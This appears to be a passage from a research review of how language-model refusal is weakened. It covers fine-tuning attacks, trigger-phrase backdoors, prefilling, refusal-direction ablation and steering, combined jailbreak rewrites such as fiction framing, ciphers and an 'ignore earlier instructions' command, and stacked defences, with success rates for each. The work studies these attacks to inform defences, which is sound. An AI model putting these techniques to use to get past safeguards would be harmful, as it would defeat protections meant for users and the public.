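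Newer open models are also vulnerable. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports attack success rates of 58.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 67.2% for Qwen3-4B and 91.3% for Llama-3-8B after harmful fine-tuning. With either of two earlier defences, the rates were still between 63% and 93%.

The number of harmful examples seems to matter more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply only when a trigger phrase was present, and found that adding more clean data made little difference. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that models became more harmful as the share of harmful data rose, but it kept the total at 5,000 examples, so the number of harmful examples rose too.

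Including examples of refusal in the fine-tuning data counteracts the harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%.

### Harmless training data

The 2023 study also found that ordinary instruction data weakened refusal, though less than harmful data did. Fine-tuning on one such dataset raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that a few harmless examples were enough to weaken refusal in GPT-4o.

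Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found much larger losses in newer open models. They compared two training methods, full fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters, and LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices.

| Training on harmless instructions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| 100 examples, all parameters | 75.4% | 63.6% |
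| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 9.1% |

The training method evidently matters as much as the data. This may be why *Jailbreak-Tuning* found only limited harm from harmless data in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

General damage to the model could explain part of Llama's loss of refusal, since its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after full training on 100 examples. This explanation is weaker for Qwen, whose score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

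Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few unusual examples cause most of the loss of refusal by pushing the parameters in the same direction as harmful data would. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 harmless examples that did this least, and the success rate was still 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random selection. Choosing examples this way reduced the loss of refusal but didn't prevent it.

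### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that a little fine-tuning is enough to remove refusal because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. They call this shallow safety alignment.

They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. If the chat model gives token v the probability P(v), and the base model gives it Q(v), the divergence is

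D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

where the sum covers every possible token. Suppose there are only two possible openings, "I" and "Sure". If the chat model gives them 98% and 2%, and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 2.16. If the models later give two possible tokens 60% and 40%, and 50% and 50%, the divergence is only 0.02.

The team paired 330 harmful instructions with prewritten harmful answers and measured how much the chat and base models' predictions diverged at each token, given the answer so far. In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

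They also made base models begin their responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma-7B. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety training only had to make them start one.

Prefilling instead supplies the opening of a harmful answer. Its success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 42.1% with five tokens supplied, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. The rate levelled off, and about 43% of responses were still not harmful with 40 tokens supplied. The effect of safety training in this model is concentrated at the start of the response but extends beyond it.

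Ordinary training provides little reason to go further. The probability of a harmful answer is

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of answer, given first token)

so training can bring it close to zero by lowering only the first factor. People rarely write examples in which an assistant begins a harmful answer and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model writes itself, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to be penalized for.

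The same concentration makes the training easy to undo. A chat model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, so fine-tuning on such answers changes the probabilities of those first tokens most. Harmless data can have a similar effect. The chat model usually begins its answers with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in many datasets omit it. Fine-tuning on these datasets produces large updates at the first few tokens, which may also disturb the openings of refusals. When the team trained Llama 2 to summarise conversations, the attack success rate reached 22.1% after ten updates and only 25.5% after more than 600.

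One test of this explanation penalized changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones. After training on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% with this penalty and 88.9% without it. With a weak penalty on every token, it was 86.2%.

However, the runs with the penalty also started with smaller updates. With the heavy penalty on early tokens but without the smaller initial updates, the success rate was 29.1%. For the conversation summaries, the smaller initial updates alone cut the rate from 23.4% to 3.8%, while the penalty alone left it at 23.1%. Protecting the first tokens therefore accounts for most of the benefit against harmful data, but the losses from harmless data seem to depend more on large early updates.

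### Training for deeper refusal

The team then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. They wrote 256 examples that begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, and mixed them with ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling with 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
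| Prefilling with 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Fine-tuning on conversation summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The training worked best against prefilling, which closely resembles the new examples. It also halved the success rate of optimised suffixes, but harmful fine-tuning still worked more than half the time. The training made the model only slightly less useful, lowering its win rate against a reference model from 51.8% to 49.5%.

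"Depth" in this work means how far into a response the model can still refuse. It doesn't mean network layers, because the model runs every layer to produce each token, including the first. It also doesn't mean the number of barriers. A model that can refuse at both the first token and the fiftieth might use the same internal direction each time.

Other methods try to add barriers by training a model to refuse while part of its refusal mechanism is missing. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) ablates one refusal direction during training, while Coalson and Hong ablate a growing set of them. In three models trained by the second method, seven or eight of the directions found during training remained more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. But their comparison version showed that a direction can be active without being a backup.

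A model can also begin to refuse and then produce harmful content anyway. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful examples and grouped 110 harmful requests by how likely the model was to open with a refusal. That probability was above 90% for 32 requests, but the model went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them.

Base models responded very differently to a refusal opening. Harmful fine-tuning seems to have taught this model to override its own refusals. Harmless fine-tuning may better preserve a model's tendency to continue a refusal once it has begun. Guo and colleagues supplied a refusal opening to a Llama-3.1-8B model that had lost refusal through harmless training, and the attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. That model had previously been trained on 10,000 extra safety examples. In a version trained on only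 256, the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%.

Defending refusal against harmful training may therefore require protecting both how a refusal begins and how it continues. Tian and colleagues propose a defence that keeps the first token's probabilities close to those of the original model and trains on complete refusals. The combination did better than either part alone in all 15 pairings of model and test.

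### Drift in the refusal directions

Fine-tuning also moves the internal directions associated with refusal. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recomputed these directions in three models during ordinary instruction tuning and found that they drifted from the originals in every model. The largest shift came early in training, and drift was strong in the layers closest to the output.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, examined what happens to a refusal cone, the region of directions that control refusal, when Llama-3.1-8B trains on ten harmful examples. They measured how far the cone had turned with

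drift = 1 − (average cosine of the angles between the old and new cones)

The drift formula compares the spaces that the two cones span, matching their closest directions in turn. For example, if one pair of directions still coincides and a second pair has moved 60° apart, the drift is 1 − (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. As training continued, the drift increased, harmful prompts aligned less with the original cone, and attacks succeeded more often. The updates also acted increasingly along the cone itself.

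Training could produce both the drift and the loss of refusal, so this correlation doesn't show that the drift causes the loss. Limiting the drift is a better test. Asif and Amiri added a penalty for changing activations within the original cone, and attack success rates after fine-tuning stayed close to those of the original models. This suggests that the cone matters, but not how many separate controls the cone contains.

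*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why harmless training reaches the small part of the model that matters for safety. A random update to billions of parameters should almost entirely miss the few directions involved, but the paper shows that training can start by missing them and still curve towards them. Under the paper's assumptions, the distance moved along these directions grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. Early in training, the damage therefore grows with at least the fourth power of time, so doubling the time multiplies it by about 16.

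Guo and colleagues seem to contradict the theory's assumption that small movements along these directions do a lot of damage. They estimated how sensitive refusal is to small parameter changes and found that extra safety training lowered the estimate about 100-fold in most layers. After training on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for a science-question task. They conclude that harmless training disrupts a fragile pathway near the output.

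But the estimate comes from the updates that would make a written refusal more likely. These updates are small when the model is already likely to refuse and large when it isn't, so both changes in sensitivity could be results of gaining and losing refusal rather than causes of them.

### Components shared with other behaviour

Harmless training may also weaken refusal because it changes components with more than one function. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B's tendency to state false information, known as hallucination. They found a direction that makes the model hallucinate more, then steered the model away from it.

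| Steering away from hallucination | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| Strength 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Strength 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| Strength 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% |
| Strength 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

The team then disabled attention heads one at a time and found that some of the heads that contribute most to hallucination also contribute to refusal. Intervening on 20 of the shared heads made attacks succeed much more often. Training a model to be more accurate could therefore weaken refusal as a side effect.

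However, strong steering along an unrelated direction might also disrupt refusal, so the table alone doesn't establish a specific link. The two behaviours also don't simply trade off against each other. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 of their models.

The components involved also depend on how a model learned to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues compared ordinary supervised training, the preference method ORPO, and supervised training on examples that explain the decision step by step. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, the first two methods produced refusal directions that resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from step-by-step explanations.

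In Llama, the component with the largest effect on refusal was an attention head after ordinary supervised training and a group of neurons in a late layer after training with explanations. ORPO spread the effect across several groups of neurons. In Gemma, both ordinary supervised training and ORPO gave all the main components moderate effects. Nguyen and colleagues call this redundant, but each component could also be contributing part of one total effect. A result about how fine-tuning removes refusal trained with one method may therefore not apply to refusal trained with another.

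### Does the model still recognise harm?

After harmful fine-tuning, a model might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them and comply anyway. Tian and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples, after which the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to separate harmful from harmless requests. In late layers, the classifiers scored above 0.97 out of 1, about the same as before fine-tuning.

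Information that separates the two sets of requests clearly survives fine-tuning, but it might not be the original harm signal. The team trained new classifiers for the fine-tuned models, and these could have relied on any difference between the sets, including topic or wording. Applying the original classifier to the fine-tuned model would be a stricter test. An even stricter test would be to strengthen the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues distinguished from refusal and see whether the model starts refusing again.

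*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that models comply with prefilled requests while their representation of harm at the end of the prompt remains intact. Prefilling can't change that representation, because the model computes it before reading any of the supplied answer. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the parameters that compute the representation, so the representation's survival after fine-tuning is informative in a way that the prefilling result is not.

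Guo and colleagues looked for the refusal signal after harmless fine-tuning. They converted the residual stream at each layer into token probabilities and found that refusal words still became more likely through the middle and late layers, but words that begin a compliant answer became even more likely. The original signal seems to have survived but been outweighed by a stronger one.

They also copied the residual stream at the start of the answer from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Doing this at the final layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model computes its first token directly from that vector, so copying it reproduces the original model's output almost by definition, wherever the damage occurred.

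Refusal can also be restored with few examples. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and after training on 5,000, 50 were enough. This is consistent with the model having kept most of what it needed to refuse, as in the small models where examples in the prompt revived suppressed behaviour. But it could also mean that refusal is easy to learn from scratch. Researchers could test this by counting how many examples a base model needs to reach the same refusal rate.

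Refusal survives fine-tuning most clearly in models trained to comply only when a trigger phrase is present. In the 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, harmful requests to one such Llama-2-7B-Chat model succeeded 90.9% of the time with the trigger but only 7.6% without it. Whatever produces refusal was still working, and the trigger bypassed it. However, the training data included refusals of requests without the trigger, so this result doesn't show that refusal survives when all the training examples are harmful.

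### One weak control or several lost together

The speed at which fine-tuning removes refusal is weak evidence about the number of barriers. On the layered account, the log-probability of compliance has a separate term for each barrier, so training on harmful answers weakens all the barriers at once. If a barrier lets a request through with probability q, the gradient on its log-odds is proportional to 1 − q, regardless of the other barriers. The gradient is therefore largest for the barriers most likely to block the request.

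Suppose each barrier starts with q at 1% and training changes all of them equally easily. With one barrier, compliance reaches 50% after 5.6 units of training. With three, compliance starts at one in a million but still reaches 50% after 9.8 units, less than twice as much training. An attacker who could disable only one of the three would raise compliance to just one in 10,000.

The spread of this loss across topics is more informative. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful examples from general topics and then asked it for malicious code. It complied with 92% to 98% of requests on three benchmarks, more than it did after training on harmful code examples. If each topic had a separate refusal mechanism, the loss should have spread less. Refusal of different topics must therefore share some parts, although these could still form one barrier or several.

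In experiments by Guo and colleagues, training on harmless data mainly damaged the opening of the refusal, and supplying an opening restored much of the rest. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, training on harmful data often left the opening in place but not the continuation. Either failure was enough to produce harmful answers, which suggests that refusal depends on both stages and that neither is a full backup for the other.

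Researchers could distinguish the remaining possibilities by protecting one candidate part of the network while training the rest on harmful examples. If the model has independent barriers, protecting any one of them should preserve refusal. If it has a single control, refusal should survive only when that control is protected. If it has dependent stages, protecting one would not be enough, because training could still break another. The penalty on the first five tokens comes close to this experiment, but it protects a position in the response rather than part of the network.

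Researchers could also run the experiment in reverse by restoring parts of the original model after fine-tuning. If restoring only the refusal direction in the middle layers brought refusal back, the loss would have a single main cause. If refusal returned only after they restored several parts together, fine-tuning must have damaged several stages that are each necessary for refusal.

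## What happens when attacks are combined

The three accounts predict different success rates when an attacker uses two attacks at once. In the worked example, where each attack alone raised compliance from 1% to 10%, the predictions for the pair ranged from 10% to 100%. Testing these predictions requires the success rates of each of the two attacks alone, both together, and the unaltered request. Few studies publish all four rates.

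### Pairs of prompt rewrites

In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 ways of rewriting a harmful request, such as translating it or setting it in a story. They had a language model apply two different rewrites in sequence to each of 520 harmful requests, covering all 132 ordered pairs. They then sent the rewritten requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek's chat model. They chose these models partly because weak attacks sometimes work on them, so the findings may not carry over to models that resist such attacks almost completely.

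Most of the rewrites did little when used alone:

| Rewrite used alone | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenario | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| False claims about what is ethical | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Argument that the harm is justified | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Simple cipher | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
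| Average of all 12 | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |

A pair of rewrites counted as successful if traces of both survived in the final prompt and the pair had a higher success rate than either rewrite alone. Only 5% to 14% of pairs met both conditions, depending on the model, and no pair met them on all three models. For example, adding a few examples of compliance after translating the prompt helped on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4.

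The percentages are out of all 132 pairs, including about half that the team excluded because too few prompts preserved both rewrites. Those pairs count as failures even though the models' resistance to them was never properly tested. Among the remaining pairs, the share that beat both components was roughly 10% to 28%.

Even that range is uncertain. The team calculated each pair's success rate only on the prompts in which both rewrites survived, but used all 520 requests for each rewrite alone. The surviving prompts may have been easier or harder than the rest. There could also be few of them, since the cut-off for keeping a pair on DeepSeek was 134 prompts. With 134 prompts, a success rate of 15% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the team counted any improvement, however small, so some pairs probably passed or failed by chance.

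### Why a weaker pair doesn't refute any account

Many pairs of attacks did worse than the stronger attack alone, which seems inconsistent with all three accounts. On the switch and single-scale accounts, each attack adds pressure towards compliance. On the layered account, an attack weakens some barriers and leaves the others unchanged. In either case, adding a second attack can't make the first less effective.

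These predictions assume that each attack has the same effect in combination as it has alone, which is often false when attacks rewrite the prompt. If one step turns a request into a cipher, the next step has to paraphrase what looks like gibberish. When the first step scrambled characters, most pairs produced no prompts in which both rewrites survived. These failures happened before the target model received anything, so they are not evidence of how it refuses.

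Checking for traces of both rewrites removes the clearest cases where they failed to combine, but a rewrite can leave a trace even when it no longer has any effect. Prompts that paired the command to ignore earlier instructions with translation, ciphers, paraphrasing or scrambled characters often kept traces of both rewrites, in an average of 338 prompts per pair. Yet these pairs succeeded only 0.76% of the time, while the four partner rewrites used alone averaged 5.1% across the three models.

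The command may have made the requests look more like attacks and so pushed the models towards refusal, in which case the accounts would predict a loss. Or the models may have struggled to understand the combined text. Bugnot and colleagues counted a response as a success only if it was unsafe and did what the original request asked, so a confused answer scored the same as a refusal.

Some rewrites may also have had overlapping effects. On DeepSeek, false claims about ethics succeeded 16.3% of the time and arguments that the harm was justified succeeded 14.4% of the time. Trying each rewrite separately would succeed on about 28% of requests if the attempts were independent. Adding their shifts in log-odds would give 38%, assuming that DeepSeek answers 5% of unaltered requests. But making the false claims first and then the argument did no better than the stronger rewrite alone on any of the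 three models. Both rewrites present the request as acceptable, so the second may add little to the first. This result would fit two attacks on the same barrier, but it would also fit a rewriting step that replaced one argument with the other.

Whether adding the fictional scenario to another rewrite appears to help depends on which of the two the pair is compared with. Adding it after a weaker rewrite often raised the success rate, but the pair still did worse than the fictional scenario alone. Pairs that began with the fictional scenario also generally did worse than it did alone. Yet the paper's discussion gives the fictional scenario followed by false claims as an example of two rewrites that reinforce each other, which is hard to reconcile with its results.

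### Combinations that attackers choose

Tests that chain rewrites at random probably underestimate what a skilled attacker can do. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 combinations of attack techniques on leading commercial models. They assembled 1,000 at random from 67 techniques, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

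| Model | Universal, random combinations | Universal, expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

The choice of techniques mattered a lot. The expert left out several that had almost no effect, or a negative one, in random combinations. The team also never used more than one text transformation at a time, because chaining them tends to produce prompts that models can't parse. This supports the view that many of the losses in the pairwise experiment came from damaged prompts.

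The expert's combinations didn't seem to expose new weaknesses. Across the two vulnerable models and five areas, the random and expert success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, so expert attacks tended to work best where random ones did. Stronger pressure on a single quantity would produce this pattern, but so would several barriers that are weak in the same areas.

The study's results don't distinguish between the accounts, because it reports each technique's average effect within combinations, not how well the technique works alone. It also tested commercial services, which usually surround the model with separate filters, so the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could come from those filters, from learned refusal or from both.

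In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) collected 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, and labelled the techniques in each. The most effective pair of techniques, telling the model how to begin its answer and mixing harmful goals with legitimate ones, succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). Combined attacks that included telling the model how to begin succeeded 31.1% of the time overall, so adding the mixed goals made no visible difference.

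With 20 conversations, the true rate for the pair could be from about 15% to 52%. The students also chose their own techniques and may have added a second one mainly when the first was failing, which would make combinations look weaker than they are. The tasks varied, and some had little to do with refusing harmful requests, such as getting the model to reveal a secret word.

### Many-shot prompts with another attack

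A fairer test combines attacks that work through separate channels, so that one can't distort the other. Many-shot prompting comes closer to this than a chain of rewrites, because its examples come before the final request and don't have to change that request's wording.

Anil and colleagues combined many-shot prompting with a prompt that tells the model how to start its answer. On requests about illegal or regulated goods, Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses more often to the combination than to many-shot prompting alone, whatever the number of examples. The combination therefore needed fewer examples to reach a given success rate.

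A separate part of the team ran a similar test on 200 HarmBench requests. Claude 2.0 answered none of them when asked directly. Many-shot prompting alone, with 128 examples, succeeded 31% of the time, and the rate rose to about 40% when the team also phrased the requests using prompts from other attacks.

The paper doesn't give the success rate of those other prompts alone, so there is no exact prediction to compare with the 40%. The best of the other attacks that need only a chat window succeeded 2% of the time. If we use that figure for the missing rate, the predictions depend heavily on how often Claude 2.0 would answer an unaltered request:

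| Assumed rate for unaltered requests | Shifts in log-odds add | Attacks defeat different barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 65% | 100% |
| 1.5% | 38% | 41% |

We saw no successes in 200 requests, which doesn't rule out either assumed rate, so the measured 40% could fit the single-scale account or the layered one. It is also higher than the 32% we would expect from one independent attempt with each attack, but not by enough to exclude that explanation, given the missing rate.

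The result shows how an attack that seems useless alone can help when combined with another. Going from 31% to 40% is a rise of 0.39 in log-odds. The same rise would increase a 1% rate to only 1.5%, a difference that a test on 200 requests would almost certainly miss.

Optimised suffixes gave a different result. A suffix greatly increased the probability of a harmful response when the prompt contained no examples, but had a much smaller effect in long many-shot prompts. If the effects of the two attacks on the log-odds simply added together, the suffix should have raised the log-odds by about the same amount at every prompt length. We would expect this shrinking effect if both attacks defeated the same barrier, since the suffix would have less effect once the examples had weakened it.

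Anil and colleagues suggest a simpler reason. They attached the suffix to every example as well as to the final request, and a suffix optimised for one position in a prompt may not work in others. Optimising a new suffix for the long prompts would have shown whether the effect really shrinks, but they didn't do this. The other many-shot tests have a similar weakness, because the added prompt changed the examples too, so the channels weren't fully separate.

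### Fine-tuning with a prompt attack

Fine-tuning and prompting are easier to separate, since one changes the model's parameters and the other changes its input. *Jailbreak-Tuning* fine-tuned GPT-4 on mostly harmless text with a small share of harmful examples. In one version the harmful examples were plain, and in another each included a prompt attack. The paper then tested both versions with and without the same prompt attack.

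The model trained on plain harmful examples provides the fair test of combining two separate attacks. It gave more harmful responses to requests that used the prompt attack than to plain requests, so the two attacks strengthened each other or at least didn't interfere. *Jailbreak-Tuning* plots these results without giving the rates, so we can't check them against the predicted values.

The paper does give rates for a stronger combination, in which the prompt attack appeared both in training and in the test:

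| GPT-4, with 0.5% harmful examples | Refusals after 3 passes through the data | Refusals after 5 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain examples, plain requests | 94.8% | 89.5% |
| Prompt attack in both | 52.1% | 48.1% |

When the training data contained no harmful examples, adding the prompt attack lowered refusals by only 2 percentage points. Each attack did little alone, but together they stopped about half of all refusals. On the layered account, each attack may remove a different barrier.

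But the model had been trained to comply when that particular prompt was present. Without the prompt, this version of GPT-4 was not much more harmful than before. The prompt had barely worked as an attack on the original model, but training had turned it into a trigger, like the trigger phrases in earlier fine-tuning studies.

Results on GPT-4o support this explanation. Fine-tuning on plain harmful examples gave a harmfulness score of about 0.35 out of 1. When the examples and test requests also included a harmless style instruction, such as to answer formally, the score was 0.7 or more. A style instruction doesn't overcome any barrier by itself, so the increase must come from what the model learned to associate with it. The effect didn't always appear in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

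Prompt attacks that worked better on the original models also tended to work better after this kind of training. This suggests that prompting and fine-tuning act on something in common, as the single-scale account would predict. But the comparison includes few prompt attacks that worked well on the original models, and a more persuasive prompt could simply be easier to learn as a trigger.

### Changing the activations as well as the text

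The experiment on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has the most complete set of rates. Steering alone made the model comply with 39% of requests, replacing its written reasoning alone made it comply with 48%, and doing both made it comply with 94%. The starting rate was 0% because the researchers chose requests that the model normally refused.

If the true starting rate was between 1% and 3%, adding the shifts in log-odds predicts a combined rate of 95% to 98%, close to the measured 94%. Two independent barriers can't produce these numbers, because their combined rate would be 39% × 48% divided by the starting rate, which exceeds 100% unless the model answers at least 19% of the requests without an attack.

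Different barriers for different requests could still explain the result. Suppose the activations alone cause 39% of the refusals, the reasoning alone causes 48%, and either is enough to cause the other 13%. Changing one would then stop only the refusals that depend on it alone, and changing both would stop them all. This is more plausible because the selection of requests excluded any that neither barrier would block. The two changes also weren't fully separate, since both came from steering along the same direction.

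For personas, many-shot examples and steering do seem to add in log-odds, but nobody has yet shown the same for refusal.

Combining ablation with a prompt attack would be especially informative in Llama-2 7B. With its default system prompt in place, removing the refusal direction succeeded on 22.6% of HarmBench requests, and optimised suffixes succeeded on 34.5%. Suppose the unaltered model answers 1% of them. The accounts would then predict very different results for both attacks together:

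| How ablation and the suffix combine | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| They defeat the same barrier | 34.5% |
| The attacker tries them separately | 49% |
| They add shifts in log-odds | 94% |

These predictions differ so much that 100 requests would be enough to tell them apart. A researcher would need to optimise the suffix on the ablated model as well as on the original, since a suffix that works on one may not work on the other. They should also repeat the test without the system prompt, because the prompt alone makes ablation much less successful.

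### Stacked defences

Combining defences raises the same questions. Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how often their seven safeguards, stacked around Vicuna-7B, refused harmless requests. Most of these safeguards are outside the model, so the results are limited evidence about learned refusal.

Each of the seven safeguards, used alone, led to refusals of between 8 and 39 of 100 harmless prompts. Across these separate runs, 60 of the prompts were refused at least once. If the refusals had been independent, the figure would have been 81, so the safeguards' mistakes overlapped more than chance would predict. But running all seven together led to 83 refusals.

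The safeguards weren't independent, even though the measured rate of 83% is close to the 81% that independence predicts. The stack refused the 60 prompts that individual safeguards had refused, plus 23 that none of them had refused alone. The overlap lowered the total, the interactions raised it, and the two effects happened to nearly cancel. A combined rate that matches a prediction therefore doesn't prove that the mechanism behind the prediction is right. The same caution applies to the 94% in the reasoning model.

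The 23 extra refusals are some evidence about the model itself, because two of the safeguards work by changing how Vicuna responds. One is a system prompt that encourages caution, and the other runs the request several times with some characters altered and takes a majority vote. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to these two acting together, along with detectors that read the model's altered activations. Two small pushes towards refusal could add up to a refusal that neither causes alone, as the single-scale account predicts. Confirming this would require a test of just those two safeguards.

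A separate guard model that checked requests and responses provided nearly all the protection against harmful requests. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time on the unprotected model and 3% of the time with the guard model. Adding the other six safeguards lowered the rate only to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers therefore also tested the other six safeguards together, without the guard model. Attacks on this stack succeeded on 57% of requests. When they attacked each safeguard separately, only 47% of requests got past all six, so the separate tests overstated the stack's strength.

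Much of that gap may come from luck in the attacks, because requiring several separate attacks to succeed lowers the rate even when the safeguards do nothing. Each separate attack searched for a new prompt, and even with no safeguards, two runs didn't always succeed on the same requests. Each run succeeded on 74% of requests, but from the correlation between runs, we can calculate that both would succeed on about 67%. Three pairs of safeguards tested separately gave similar figures of 65% to 67%, while attacks on the assembled pairs succeeded 72% to 76% of the time.

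Multiplying success rates can also mislead by counting the same refusals more than once. The rate for each of the six safeguards already includes Vicuna's own refusals, so the product counts them six times. That product is 14%, far below the measured 57%. Counting the refusals once raises the prediction to about 64%. Researchers who combine attacks on learned refusal face the same problem, so they need the rate for unaltered requests.

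### The accounts compared with the results

These studies report averages over many requests, which can't distinguish the switch account from the single-scale account, so the two accounts get the same verdict on every combination below. "Not checked" means that published results may exist.

| Combination | Switch or single scale | Layered | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt rewrites (Bugnot and colleagues) | No clear test, because rewrites can damage each other | No clear test, for the same reason | Success on unaltered requests |
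| Many-shot prompting with other prompt attacks, 31% alone and about 40% together (Anil and colleagues) | Fits | Fits | Success of the other prompts alone |
| Many-shot prompting with an optimised suffix, whose effect shrinks (Anil and colleagues) | Counts against simple addition | Fits if both defeat the same barrier | A suffix optimised for long prompts |
| Fine-tuning on plain harmful examples with a prompt attack (*Jailbreak-Tuning*) | Fits | Fits | Exact success rates |
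| Steering with replaced reasoning, 39% and 48% alone and 94% together | Fits | Fits only if the barriers aren't independent | Starting rate on unselected requests |
| Steering with many-shot examples, on personas | Fits | Counts against independent barriers | The same test on refusal |
| Ablation with a prompt attack | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Seven stacked safeguards (Alotaibi and Ahmed) | Mostly external to the model | Mostly external to the model | A test of only the safeguards that act through the model's own refusal |
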